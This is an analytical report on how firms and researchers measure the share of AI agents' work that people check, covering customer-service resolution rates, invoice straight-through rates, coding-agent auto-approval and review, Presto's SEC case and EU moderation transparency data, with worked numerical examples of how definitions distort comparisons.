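Software comes closest to having a published validation rate. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample of public repositories, about 88% of agents' merged pull requests in February 2026 had a human review on record.

Salesforce (2026) reports an average resolution rate of 76% for Fin, an AI customer service agent that works by chat, email and phone. Salesforce published the figure in September 2026, when it completed its purchase of the company that makes Fin. The announcement doesn't state what period the average covers or whether firms with more conversations count for more. In an earlier post, Intercom (2026), as the company was then called, described the average as "across customers", which suggests that each firm counts equally.

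The company, now also called Fin, divides the number of conversations the agent resolved by the number in which it had a chance to answer. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if, after the agent's last answer, the customer either confirms that it helped or leaves without asking for more. A conversation can therefore count as resolved when the customer gives up in frustration, although Fin deducts the resolution if they return to the same conversation for more help.

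The remaining 24% is the share of conversations that staff took over, not the share that people checked. Suppose the agent answers 1,000 customers and resolves 760 conversations, and staff take over the other 240. In 180 of those, the employee ignores what the agent wrote and starts again from the customer's question. In the other 60, the employee reads the agent's answer and corrects it. The next day, a supervisor reads 100 of the resolved conversations and marks each answer right or wrong. People have checked the agent's work in 160 conversations, or 16%.

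An employee may also have joined a resolved conversation before it closed. Sher describes the resolution rate as the share of conversations that Fin resolves without human involvement. But under the billing rules on the same page, a conversation counts as resolved even if an employee joins after Fin has answered, provided the customer hasn't asked for more help.

In finance operations, the most common measure is the straight-through rate, which *Why Benchmark Your AP Performance?* (Scheer, 2026) defines as the share of invoices processed without manual intervention. *AP in 2026* (Bartolini, 2026) reports an average rate of 38.3%, based on a survey of 194 leaders in accounts payable (the department that pays suppliers), finance and purchasing between March and May 2026. Bottomline, which sells payment software, sponsored the report.

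It would be a mistake to conclude that people checked the other 61.7% of invoices. Only 19.9% were exceptions, such as an invoice that doesn't match the order. So at least 41.8% of invoices needed some manual work without being exceptions:

100% − 38.3% − 19.9% = 41.8%

Some of that work was probably approval by a manager, which is validation if she examined the invoice. Some of it was probably copying figures from paper invoices into a computer, which doesn't check anyone's work. On average, only 45.7% of suppliers send their invoices electronically. The survey also covers all invoice processing, whether or not it involves AI. Only 58% of the organisations were using or piloting AI in accounts payable, so much of the straight-through processing may come from older software that follows fixed rules.

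Other finance figures come from different populations. The Hackett Group, a consultancy, found an average touchless rate of 60% among customers of accounts-payable software, who have presumably automated more than most firms. On Scheer's benchmarks for companies that sell products, 60% would be "excellent" in the first year after automation but "fair/poor" later.

As a rough benchmark, Scheer also says that exceptions rise from 8% of invoices without automation to between 12% and 18% with it, partly because software takes the easy invoices and leaves people with the difficult ones. That can raise the rate only if it is calculated as a share of the invoices that reach a person, rather than of all invoices. If a firm has 1,000 invoices, 80 of them exceptions, and software handles 500 easy ones, exceptions are still 8% of all invoices but 16% of those that reach a person. Her other reasons,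 such as stricter matching rules and better detection of mismatches, could raise the rate on either basis.

Lawyers and other professionals check a document before they put their name to it, so a firm can say that a person signs off everything without measuring anything. The closest evidence is probably McKinsey's 2024 survey, in which respondents in these fields were much more likely than others to report full review of AI-generated content. The rate also depends on the unit counted. If an agent drafts a 40-clause contract and the lawyer reads only the ten clauses she considers risky before signing, the rate is 100% by contract and 25% by clause.

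The ratios for software (88%), finance (62%) and customer service (24%) measure different things, so they are not evidence that people check the largest share of agents' work in software and the smallest in customer service, though that ranking could be right.

### Dynatrace's split by function

Dynatrace's survey appears to solve this problem because leaders at large firms answered the same question about every function: how far AI or people currently drive the work.

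| Function | Mostly AI-driven | Shared | Mostly human-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing and reporting | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Cybersecurity | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Customer service and support | 39% | 51% | 10% |
| Legal | 22% | 62% | 16% |

The pattern is plausible, because legal work often depends on judgement and mistakes can be expensive, so firms may well keep people more closely involved. But the split between AI-driven and human-driven work isn't a validation rate, because driving work is different from checking it. If an agent prepares a whole tax report and an accountant then reads every line, the work is mostly AI-driven but its validation rate is 100%. If a lawyer writes a contract herself and uses an agent only to look up company addresses, which she pastes in without checking, the work is mostly human-driven but its validation rate is 0%.

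Dynatrace also doesn't state whether the percentages are shares of respondents, projects or work. The rows for different functions may also describe different firms, since 12% of the leaders said their firm uses agents for legal work, compared with 51% for data processing. If only leaders whose firms use agents for a function answered about it, the legal row comes from about 110 people and the data-processing row from about 470. Firms that already use agents for legal work may be unusual in other ways, so some of the difference between the rows could come from differences between the firms.

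Firms in different industries can also disagree about which functions are safe to automate. PYMNTS, a business publication, surveyed 60 chief operating officers of large US firms in April 2025. Technology firms reported that detecting fraud and errors was mostly automated, while services firms reported this for writing code. The survey is old by the standards of AI, and if it covered its three sectors evenly, each result comes from about 20 people. But it suggests that a figure for "software" or "finance" may partly reflect which industries took part.

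### Two firms with different task mixes

Comparing firms in the same function removes some of these problems, but a firm's overall rate still depends on its mix of tasks. Suppose firms A and B each use an agent to pay suppliers, and each agent completes 1,000 tasks.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tasks | 900 | 500 |
| Share of low-risk tasks checked | 20% | 10% |
| High-risk tasks | 100 | 500 |
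| Share of high-risk tasks checked | 95% | 90% |
| Total tasks checked | 275 | 500 |
| Overall validation rate | 27.5% | 50% |

Firm A checks a larger share of both low-risk and high-risk tasks than firm B, yet its overall rate is little more than half of firm B's. This is because most of firm A's work is low-risk, which both firms seldom check, while half of firm B's is high-risk, which both nearly always check. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

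The remedy is standardisation, which means calculating what each firm's rate would be if both had the same task mix:

standardised rate = (standard share of low-risk tasks × firm's low-risk rate) + (standard share of high-risk tasks × firm's high-risk rate)

With an equal mix, firm A's rate is (50% × 20%) + (50% × 95%) = 57.5%, and firm B's is (50% × 10%) + (50% × 90%) = 50%. Health researchers use the same method to compare death rates between a town with many pensioners and a town with many students.

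The choice of standard mix changes the scores:

| Standard mix (low-risk : high-risk) | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 : 10, as at firm A | 27.5% | 18% |
| 70 : 30, as in both firms' work combined | 42.5% | 34% |
| 50 : 50, as at firm B | 57.5% | 50% |

Firm A has the higher standardised rate whatever the standard mix, because it checks a larger share of both kinds of task. If each firm checks a larger share of one kind, the ranking can depend on the mix. Suppose firm C checks 40% of its low-risk tasks and 80% of its high-risk ones. With an equal mix, firm C's rate is 60% and firm A's is 57.5%. If 70% of the tasks are high-risk, firm A's rate is 72.5% and firm C's is 68%. So it's worth publishing the rate for each kind of task alongside the standardised rate.

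A standardised rate is also hypothetical. Firm A's staff made 275 checks. To check the same shares of an equal mix of tasks, they would have to make 575, including 475 on high-risk tasks, which probably take longer to check. Without more reviewers, firm A might not be able to keep checking 95% of those tasks. Its standardised rate of 57.5% is therefore a fair basis for comparing its current habits with firm B's, but it doesn't predict how much firm A would check if its work became riskier.

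### Why the firms need the same risk classes

Standardisation works only if the firms draw the line between low and high risk in the same place. Suppose two more firms, D and E, have identical work and identical habits. Each makes 1,000 payments:

- 600 are below £1,000, and nobody checks them.
- 300 are between £1,000 and £10,000, and staff check half.
- 100 are above £10,000, and staff check all of them.

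Both firms check 250 payments, or 25%. But firm D calls a payment high-risk if it is above £10,000, while firm E uses £1,000.

| | Firm D | Firm E |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk rate | 150 ÷ 900 = 17% | 0 ÷ 600 = 0% |
| High-risk rate | 100 ÷ 100 = 100% | 250 ÷ 400 = 62.5% |
| Standardised rate, equal mix | 58% | 31% |

Standardisation created a 27-point gap between two firms that do exactly the same thing. The unadjusted rates would have been the better comparison here.

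Payments are an easy case because the firms could agree on a threshold in pounds. It is harder to say whether a wrong answer about a medicine's side effects belongs in the same class as a £10,000 payment, so standardisation is more promising within a function than between functions. Firms that use the same broad classes can still face different risks. For example, firm D's large payments might mostly go to suppliers it has used for years, while firm E's payments of the same size mostly go to new ones.

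### What firms call an agent

A firm has to decide which of its systems are agents before it can count agents' work. PYMNTS defines agents as software that operates entirely without human oversight. Under that definition, a system whose work people check is not an agent, so the validation rate for agents is always zero.

Dynatrace takes a much broader view of what agentic systems include. The technologies that leaders said they use include chatbots and generative AI (70%), predictive and analytical AI (68%), computer vision (46%) and autonomous systems and robotics (45%). A firm with this range in mind might count a program that forecasts demand as an agentic system.

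The choice of which programs count as agents can change a rate tenfold. Suppose an insurer has an agent that settles 1,000 claims a month, of which staff check 400. It also has an older program that sorts 9,000 emails a month by keyword, which nobody checks. If only the claims agent counts, the rate is 400 ÷ 1,000, or 40%. If the email program also counts because the marketing department has started calling it an agent, the rate is 400 ÷ 10,000, or 4%.

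### Where the system ends

Firms also have to decide where the agent's job starts and finishes. Upstart, a US company whose AI models assess borrowers, publishes an unusually precise definition. According to its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), 91% of loans in the first half of 2026 were "fully automated", meaning that they required no human involvement by Upstart from start to finish. The calculation excludes draws on Upstart's revolving credit line.

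For personal loans, "start to finish" runs from the borrower's first request for a rate until the money is paid out. For car loans and home equity credit lines, it ends at approval, because local rules and outside parties sometimes require a person to act before the money is paid out. A car loan can therefore count as fully automated even if a person has to handle it before the borrower gets the money.

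Suppose another lender makes 900 personal loans and 100 car loans. Its system handles 830 of the personal loans without help up to payment, and 80 of the car loans without help up to approval. On Upstart's definition, it has automated 910 loans, or 91%. If every car loan then needs a person before payment, a competitor with the same results that measured all loans up to payment would report 83%.

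The words "required" and "by Upstart" also limit what the rate measures. It wouldn't change if an Upstart employee chose to look over a loan that needed no attention, or if a car dealer read the paperwork. It also leaves out applications that an employee examined and turned down, because the denominator contains only loans that went ahead. Upstart cautions that the percentage may vary with the mix of loans it offers, which is the problem that firms A and B had.

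### Default settings

Two firms can buy the same kind of product and get different rates because of how the vendor designed it. Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending, says its agents for expense claims approve low-risk claims themselves and escalate only 10% to 15% to people. According to a later announcement (Ramp, 2026), its agent for suppliers' bills fills in the accounting details, and the customer's staff then review the bill.

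These are the vendor's own descriptions, and they don't show how carefully staff check the agents' work. If staff examine everything that reaches them, a firm that uses the expense agents for 1,000 claims and has 125 escalated would have a validation rate of 12.5%. If the firm also used the bill agent for 1,000 bills, all of which go to staff, its rate would rise to 56% (1,125 ÷ 2,000), even if its managers hadn't changed their minds about how much oversight agents need.

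A firm's settings can also affect its resolution rate in odd ways. Fin lets a firm send certain topics straight to its staff, and conversations the agent had no chance to answer don't count towards the rate. Suppose two shops each receive 1,000 enquiries, including 200 refund disputes. At each shop, the agent can resolve 600 of the 800 ordinary enquiries but only 20 of the disputes.

| | Agent tries everything | Disputes go straight to staff |
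|---|---|---|
| Conversations the agent had a chance to answer | 1,000 | 800 |
| Conversations it resolved | 620 | 600 |
| Resolution rate | 62% | 75% |
| Share of all conversations it resolved | 62% | 60% |

The shop where people do more of the work has the higher resolution rate. The last row, which Fin calls the automation rate, is a better measure of how much the agent handles, but it doesn't show how much of that work people check.

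When a customer asks for a person, another setting makes the agent collect more information before handing over the conversation. If the customer then goes quiet, the conversation counts as resolved, according to Sher. A firm that turned this setting on could see its resolution rate rise because customers gave up while waiting for a human.

### Automated checks counted as review

Accounts-payable software often performs a three-way match, comparing an invoice with the purchase order and the record of what arrived. Bartolini counts an invoice that passes this match as cleared without human review. Dynatrace, by contrast, counts data quality checks as human validation, although software can run them unattended.

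If software runs an automatic match on all 1,000 of a firm's invoices and staff examine the 200 that fail, the firm could report that it checks 100% of invoices or 20%, depending on whether it counts the automatic match. Only the 20% is a validation rate, because it counts checks by people. The automatic match may well be the more reliable check for a wrong amount, so the firm has good reason to report it separately. Software teams face the same choice when one agent reviews another's pull request.

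### Checks by contractors and customers

When a firm reports how often people intervene, it may leave out people who work for someone else. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes an extreme case. Presto sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2023, Presto told investors that the system had consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%.

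The rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In the first version of Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in countries such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. In a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023, workers still entered about 70% of orders. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

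So the same restaurants could have had a human intervention rate below 5% or of 100%, depending on whose staff were included. Neither figure is a validation rate, because a worker who enters an order is doing part of the job herself, though she may also notice that the software misheard "no onions". Presto later disclosed that its workers would "enter, review, validate and correct orders". A validation rate would have to separate reviewing orders from entering them.

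Customers also check agents' work. Someone who tells Fin "that helped" has presumably read its answer and accepted it. If 150 of 1,000 customers do this and the firm's staff review another 50 conversations, the rate is 20% if customers' checks are included and 5% otherwise. A customer can judge whether an answer was useful but may not know that the agent has misquoted the returns policy, so a firm that includes customers' checks should report them separately.

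### Missing logs

Gaps in the records can make two identical firms look different. If a customer doesn't reply to a clarifying question from Fin, the conversation eventually closes without counting as resolved or escalated. Sher warns that some firms connected to Fin through its API receive no resolution or escalation event for such conversations.

Two firms can escalate the same share of conversations but report different rates. Suppose each has 1,000 conversations, of which the agent resolves 600 and escalates 200, while 200 end in silence. If one firm divides its escalations by all conversations, it would report a rate of 20%. If the other divides by only the 800 conversations for which it received an event, it would report 25%.

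Firms may also lack records of the agent's individual steps, and a firm that records only final results can't calculate the share of tool calls that people checked. In Dynatrace's survey, 27% of leaders named recording comprehensive logs and traces as a way to validate agents' work. Others may keep logs for different purposes, since 52% said they use logging, metrics and tracing tools to monitor agents.

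### Incentives to report high or low rates

Investors tend to like automation because it lets a firm grow without hiring as many people. Upstart describes its percentage of fully automated loans as a driver of its profit margin and efficiency. A firm raising money therefore has a reason to choose a definition under which people seem to do little.

Presto had such a reason because it was presenting itself as a fast-growing AI company, and it received about $50 million from share sales linked to its stock-market listing in September 2022. The SEC found that several executives had raised concerns about the figures. One wrote in January 2023 that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". An analyst who covered the shares thought the published rates covered any human intervention, and did not learn otherwise until Presto's filing in November 2023. By December 2023, Presto was reporting an average rate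 of 85% across restaurants for its own technology, even when counting only intervention by restaurant staff.

Vendors can benefit from a generous definition too. Sher gives Fin's price as $0.99 per resolution, so counting silent customers as satisfied raises both the published rate and the bill. Fin's clients can limit this because they can look up every conversation they paid for and complain. Fin also charges $0.99 when a client has instructed the agent to finish a procedure by handing the customer to a person, so the number of "outcomes" a firm pays for doesn't measure how often the agent worked alone.

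With regulators, firms usually have an incentive to overstate human review instead. Routine sign-off doesn't count as human involvement under EU data protection law, so a firm whose staff merely click "approve" has a reason to describe those clicks as real reviews. This is an inference from the rules, whereas the SEC documented what Presto told investors.

A firm could satisfy both investors and regulators without saying anything false. Suppose a lender's agent decides 10,000 applications. It approves 7,000 on its own, and staff sign off all 3,000 refusals but examine only 300 of them. The lender can tell investors that 70% of its decisions are fully automated and tell its regulator that a person signs off every refusal, although its validation rate, the share of all applications that staff examine, is 3%.

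## Can a rate be compared from one year to the next?

A firm that keeps the same definitions every year avoids many of the problems of comparing two firms. But its rate can still change even if everyone checks as carefully as before. New users may join, people may give agents new tasks, the agent's maker may change a default setting, or whoever runs a survey may reword its question.

### New users

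In Anthropic's study, experienced Claude Code users fully auto-approved about twice as large a share of their sessions as new users did. Suppose the shares are exactly 20% for new users and 40% for experienced ones, and new users run 80% of all sessions. The overall auto-approve rate is:

(80% × 20%) + (20% × 40%) = 24%

The next year, the experienced users work more and run half of all sessions:

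(50% × 20%) + (50% × 40%) = 30%

The rate has risen by six points although nobody has changed their habits. The same rise would appear if some new users had gained experience and started to auto-approve more. Those users would have changed their habits, even though each group's rate stayed the same.

The weights have to be shares of sessions, because the rate is a percentage of sessions. If 80 of 100 users are new but each experienced user runs five times as many sessions, the overall rate is 31%. Weighting by users would give 24%.

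A fast-growing product can show the opposite trend. If newcomers run 90% of sessions in the third year and each group's auto-approval rate rises by two percentage points, the overall rate falls from 30% to 24%.

### Splitting a change into mix and behaviour

An analyst who knows each group's share and rate in both years can work out how much of a change came from the mix of groups:

mix part = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × average of old and new rates

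behaviour part = sum over groups of average of old and new shares × (new rate − old rate)

The two parts add up to the total change. In the first example, the mix part is six points and the behaviour part is zero. The table shows what happens if experienced users also raise their own rate from 40% to 50%.

| Group | Share of sessions | Auto-approve rate | Mix part | Behaviour part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
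| New users | 80% → 50% | 20% → 20% | −6 points | 0 |
| Experienced users | 20% → 50% | 40% → 50% | +13.5 points | +3.5 points |
| All | | 24% → 35% | +7.5 points | +3.5 points |

The averages are a compromise between two other ways of splitting the change. Using the old rates for the mix part and the new shares for the behaviour part would give six points for mix and five for behaviour. Using the new rates and the old shares would give nine for mix and two for behaviour. When both mix and behaviour change a lot, it's worth publishing the range.

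*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studies pull requests in public code projects at prominent AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. It counts a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation, so late reviews don't distort the trend.

The human review rate fell by more than half in eight months for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. But it rose slightly in the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter of the study. The figures below for the other repositories were calculated by subtraction.

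| Repositories | Merged pull requests, October 2025 | Reviewed | Merged pull requests, June 2026 | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 332 active throughout | 1,074 | 40.9% | 1,677 | 43.6% |
| All others | 543 | 46% | 6,104 | 13% |
| Total | 1,617 | 42.6% | 7,781 | 19.8% |

With these two groups, the formulas attribute about six points of the 23-point fall to mix and 17 to behaviour. The behaviour part of the fall comes entirely from the other repositories, but that doesn't prove that anyone there became less careful. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the number of repositories in the study with at least five pull requests grew from 825 to 1,152. Many of the unreviewed changes in June may have come from projects that were barely active in October. The formulas remove only the changes in mix that the analyst's groups capture, and the rest counts as behaviour.

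Whether the rate in the 332 repositories looks steady also depends on which months are compared. It was 29% in February and 53% in April, so a comparison that started in February would show a rise of 14 points. With so few accounts, one or two could cause swings of this size. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume, not by AI use, so these are not review rates for agents' work.

### New tasks

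The same formulas work for tasks. Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes 1,000 payments a month and people check 200 of them, a rate of 20%. The firm then has the agent also update 4,000 supplier addresses a month, and nobody checks these updates. The rate drops to 4% (200 ÷ 5,000), although people still check 20% of payments.

The mix part can't be calculated for a completely new kind of task, because the task has no rate for the earlier year. The simplest solution is to report the old tasks separately. The rate for payments is still 20%, and a new series for address updates starts at 0%.

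Tasks can also grow while the firm's categories stay the same. Excluding the high-volume accounts, Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 863 pull requests merged in October 2025 and 9,697 merged in June 2026. People reviewed 71% of these in both months, though the rate ranged from 62% to 79% in between. But the average reviewed pull request grew from about 490 changed lines to about 770. Reviewers left an average of about 1.1 comments on each in both months, so comments per 1,000 lines fell from 2.19 to 1.44.

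Fewer comments per line may mean that reviewers read less closely, or that the code needed less correction. The line counts also include software-generated files, which reviewers may reasonably skip. Either way, the average review covered more code in June than in October, and the 71% doesn't reflect that difference. It also doesn't reflect the rise in unreviewed pull requests from about 250 a month to about 2,800 because total volume grew.

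### New product defaults

A company can change the rate for thousands of users at once by altering its agent's default settings. In October 2025, Anthropic added sandboxing to Claude Code. By default, a sandboxed command can change files only in the folder where the agent is working, and can reach only approved internet addresses. The user gets a permission prompt only when the agent tries to go beyond these limits. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

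Auto mode goes further by replacing most prompts with an automated check. According to Anthropic, Claude can read files, and edit those within the project, without any approval. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow each one. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for another way. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude may also ask for permission itself.

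The table applies these settings to an invented session of 100 tool calls, made up of 50 file reads, 20 edits within the project and 30 commands. It assumes that the user answers every prompt, that Anthropic's 84% holds for this session and that the classifier blocks nothing.

| Setting | Calls that the user decides | Rate by tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 50 | 50% |
| Manual approval with sandboxing | 8 | 8% |
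| Auto mode | 0 | 0% |

Actual checking may fall by much less. If the user had read only ten of the 50 prompts and clicked through the rest, auto mode would reduce the share of calls she examined from 10% to zero.

Changing the default also affects the approval rate. Suppose the user would refuse two of the 50 requests under manual approval, for an approval rate of 96%. If sandboxing removes 42 harmless requests, she refuses the same two out of eight, and the rate falls to 75%. She appears to have become stricter, although her decisions on those eight requests haven't changed.

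Anthropic introduced auto mode in stages, so the data can't be split cleanly at a single date. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) dates the first preview, on the Team plan, to 24 March 2026 and the general release to 10 July. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, though users who had set a different default could keep it. Enterprise customers still had to opt in. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. An average for all of 2026 would therefore combine several approval systems, in proportions that depend on which plans people use.

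Users were also removing prompts themselves before the default changed. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. Auto mode ignores such rules and sends the commands to the classifier. For these users, the new default may have added an automated check, but the rate of human decisions would stay the same, because no person decided on those commands before or after the change.

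A setting's name can also mislead an analyst. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, users now see the mode in which a person reviews every action as "Manual", but its value in the software is still `default`. An analyst who took `default` to mean the product's current default would classify manually approved sessions as auto mode.

*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a similar change in the coding tool Cursor, made with a feature called Auto-review. Settings and sandboxing already cover many commands, and a classifier judges most of the rest. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent first receives an explanation of the block, and only some blocks lead to a request to the user. About 7% of chats are interrupted by at least one such request.

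Gomes and McPeak compare these figures with the about 40% of actions that some business customers had previously seen blocked. But the 40% seems to be a share of all actions at those firms, while the 4% is a share of the actions that reach the classifier. If 100 of an agent's 1,000 actions reached the classifier and it blocked four, that would be 4% of the actions that reached it but 0.4% of all actions. The 7% is a share of chats, so it can't be compared with either figure.

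Auto-review is on by default for new Cursor users, while existing users have to turn it on. This difference alone may lead new users to approve fewer actions by hand than experienced users, the reverse of the pattern in Anthropic's study. Anyone comparing the two groups would need to know which setting each person used.

### New survey wording

McKinsey's surveys show how much a definition can change while a chart keeps the same title. Tinkoff and colleagues list the definitions of AI use in a note under their chart, which starts in 2018. The 2017 figure comes from McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale*.

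| Years | What counted as using AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Using it in a core part of the business or at scale | 20% |
| 2018–2019 | Building at least one AI capability into processes or products | 47%, then 58% |
| 2020–2024 | Having adopted it in at least one business function | Between 50% and 78% |
| 2025–2026 | Using it regularly in at least one business function | 88%, then 89% |

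The share of firms using AI more than doubled in 2018, when the second definition was introduced, and fell by eight percentage points in 2020, when the third was. Some of the 2018 rise was probably real growth, but the new definition also counted firms testing AI in one product, which the 2017 definition left out. Firms giving up AI are unlikely to explain the 2020 fall, but the new definition may not be the only cause, because different people answered each year. The comparison between 2025 and 2026 is safer because the definition stayed the same.

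A small change to a question about review could also change the reported rate. In McKinsey's 2024 survey, 27% of respondents said employees review all AI-generated content before use. Suppose another 20% work at firms that review everything, but some of it only after use. If the next survey left out "before use", the share could rise to 47% without anyone reviewing more.

The 2026 question was about whether firms have a rule on human checks, so its results can't extend the 2024 series. Someone could easily put the two results on one chart by mistake, since both are percentages of respondents and both concern human review.

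Answers can also change when a survey asks about a whole business function instead of each use of AI. Earlier McKinsey surveys asked how each use affected costs and revenue, then combined the answers for each function. In 2026, McKinsey asked about the whole function directly. If it did the same with review, a customer service manager whose staff check every drafted email but no chatbot messages might go from reporting full review of emails to reporting partial review of the whole function.

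A survey company can measure the effect of new wording by asking a random half of respondents the old question and the other half the new one. If 27% say yes to the old question and 40% to the new one in the same month, the 13-point gap is an estimate of the wording's effect. Without such an overlap, the company has to start a new series for the new question.

### Following the same people

Another partial remedy is to compare answers from the same people in both years. Tinkoff and colleagues did this for the 552 people who completed McKinsey's survey in both 2025 and 2026, and report that this group's answers fully reflected those of the overall sample. This makes it less likely that the year's results came from a change in who answered. But the check appears in a note to the findings on staff numbers, and it can't correct for a change in the question. People who answer twice may also differ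 from those who answer once.

Repeat respondents also make small changes easier to detect. Suppose about half of the 552 people say yes to a question, and between the two years 10% switch from no to yes and 5% from yes to no. The share saying yes rises by five points, with a margin of error of about 3.2 points:

margin of error = 1.96 × √((0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05²) ÷ 552)

With two separate random samples of 552, the margin would be about 5.9 points, so a five-point rise could easily be chance.

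A panel follows the same people, who gain experience every year. If Claude Code users in a panel went from auto-approving 20% of sessions to 40%, the panel would show that rise even in a year when newcomers pulled the overall rate down. A panel is therefore good evidence of whether people change their habits, but not of how much of this year's work people check.

Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the date in a study of 400 people who reviewed agents' pull requests. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a model that predicted approval from the number of such reviews the person had already done and the calendar date. On average, more experience made approval more likely, and the date had almost no effect. These estimates are probably rough, since the typical reviewer in the study had only 17 reviews, and a person's experience always increases with the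 date.

They also found that, in the same repositories, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 38% to 29% between January and June 2025, while the rate for agents' pull requests rose from 31% in January to 42% in July. So reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But they didn't follow the same reviewers over time, because only 26 reviewers of agents' work had enough reviews in both periods.

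Even when a study follows the same people over time, a change in how much each of them contributes to the data can affect the comparison, as Yu and colleagues' two measures of the rise in approvals show. Approvals rose by 6.7 points between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, and by 14.5 points between the first and last tenths of all reviews, ordered by experience. The second figure is larger partly because the tenths are further apart than the halves. But if reviews were ordered by their number in each person's sequence, as the description suggests, someone with ten reviews couldn't appear in the last tenth. That tenth would come only from the most active reviewers, who may always have approved more.

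### More auto-approval, fewer unreviewed merges

Auto-approval is more common among experienced Claude Code users, yet the share of public repositories that merged all of their agents' changes without human review fell between May 2025 and February 2026. Both findings can be true because the checks happen at different stages. A permission prompt comes before a single action, and a code review comes after the agent has finished a whole change.

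Suppose a developer's agent makes 40 tool calls to fix a bug. In her first month, she approves 20 of them individually and merges the fix without review. By the next year, she auto-approves all 40, and a colleague reviews the fix before it merges. The share of tool calls checked has fallen from 50% to zero, while the share of pull requests checked has risen from zero to 100%.

Some teams seem to work this way. Anthropic reports that engineers at Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro let agents run in auto mode and then review the finished pull requests. It also notes that developers can review edits within a project later, through version control, which is presumably one reason auto mode allows those edits. But no published data cover the same developers at both stages, so it isn't clear how many replaced one check with the other.

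Anthropic compared users with different amounts of experience, so its figures don't show a trend from one year to the next. Agarwal and colleagues followed repositories over time, but a repository joined their series only when it received its first pull request from an agent. Projects that adopted agents later may have had stricter review rules from the start, in which case some of the fall came from those projects joining the series.

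The share of repositories that merge all their agents' changes without review could also have fallen partly because each repository merged more changes. If each change has a 50% chance of going unreviewed, a repository that merges one change has a 50% chance of merging everything unreviewed, while one that merges three has a 12.5% chance. Higher volume can't be the whole explanation, because the share of agents' pull requests without review also fell steeply.

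More auto-approval could eventually lower the review rate again by increasing the number of pull requests. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers produce about 25% more pull requests, though they may have been more productive to begin with. If a team's pull requests rose from 100 a month to 125 and its reviewers still had time for only 80, its review rate would fall from 80% to 64%, even if the reviewers read those 80 as carefully as before.

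## Could common reporting rules make the figures comparable?

Many differences between published rates arise because each company chooses its own definitions. Two regulators have limited that choice in related fields. The European Union requires online platforms to state how automated each decision to restrict content was, and California required developers of self-driving cars to report how often a person took over. Both rules produced figures that researchers could compare across firms.

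### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online platforms. When a platform restricts a user's content or account, Article 17 requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains, the statement must include the facts behind the decision and whether the platform used automated means. Platforms also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Each entry records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

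These labels describe how a platform reached a decision, so they don't give a validation rate. Suppose a platform's AI screens 1,000 posts. It removes 50 by itself and sends another 50 to moderators, who remove ten and leave 40 up. The database gets only 60 entries, because a post that stays up needs no statement of reasons. Moderators took part in ten of those 60 decisions, or 17%. But they examined 50% of the 100 posts that the AI picked out, and 5% of the 1,000 that it screened. The platform also has to decide whether to label the ten removals "partially" or "not" automated, since the AI found the posts and moderators decided to remove them.

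The largest platforms also publish summary reports, and since July 2025 they have had to use the Commission's templates for them. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first of these standardised reports with the database for eight social media platforms, using data that covered 630 million entries from the second half of 2025.

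TikTok labelled 91% of its entries as fully automated, while X labelled nearly all of its as not automated, even though it often acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram labelled none as fully automated, but described extensive automated moderation in their own reports. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already noted this contradiction at both platforms, so the new templates didn't remove it.

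Even the number of decisions often differed between the two sources. The table covers actions platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their rules.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
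| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

Late entries may explain part of TikTok's gap, because its typical entry reached the database more than two weeks after the decision. They can't explain LinkedIn's gap, because its entries typically arrived within a day. Some of the gaps probably come from how platforms classify decisions. For example, Snapchat attributed 1.76 million actions to users' notices of illegal content in its database entries, but 2,961 in its own report.

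Trujillo and colleagues also compared how much automation each platform reported in the database and in its own report, and found the largest gap at Pinterest. Pinterest labelled 99% of its database entries as partially automated and reported very high levels of full automation in its own report. The researchers counted partially and fully automated entries together, so the two figures should have been nearly equal, which makes the gap hard to interpret.

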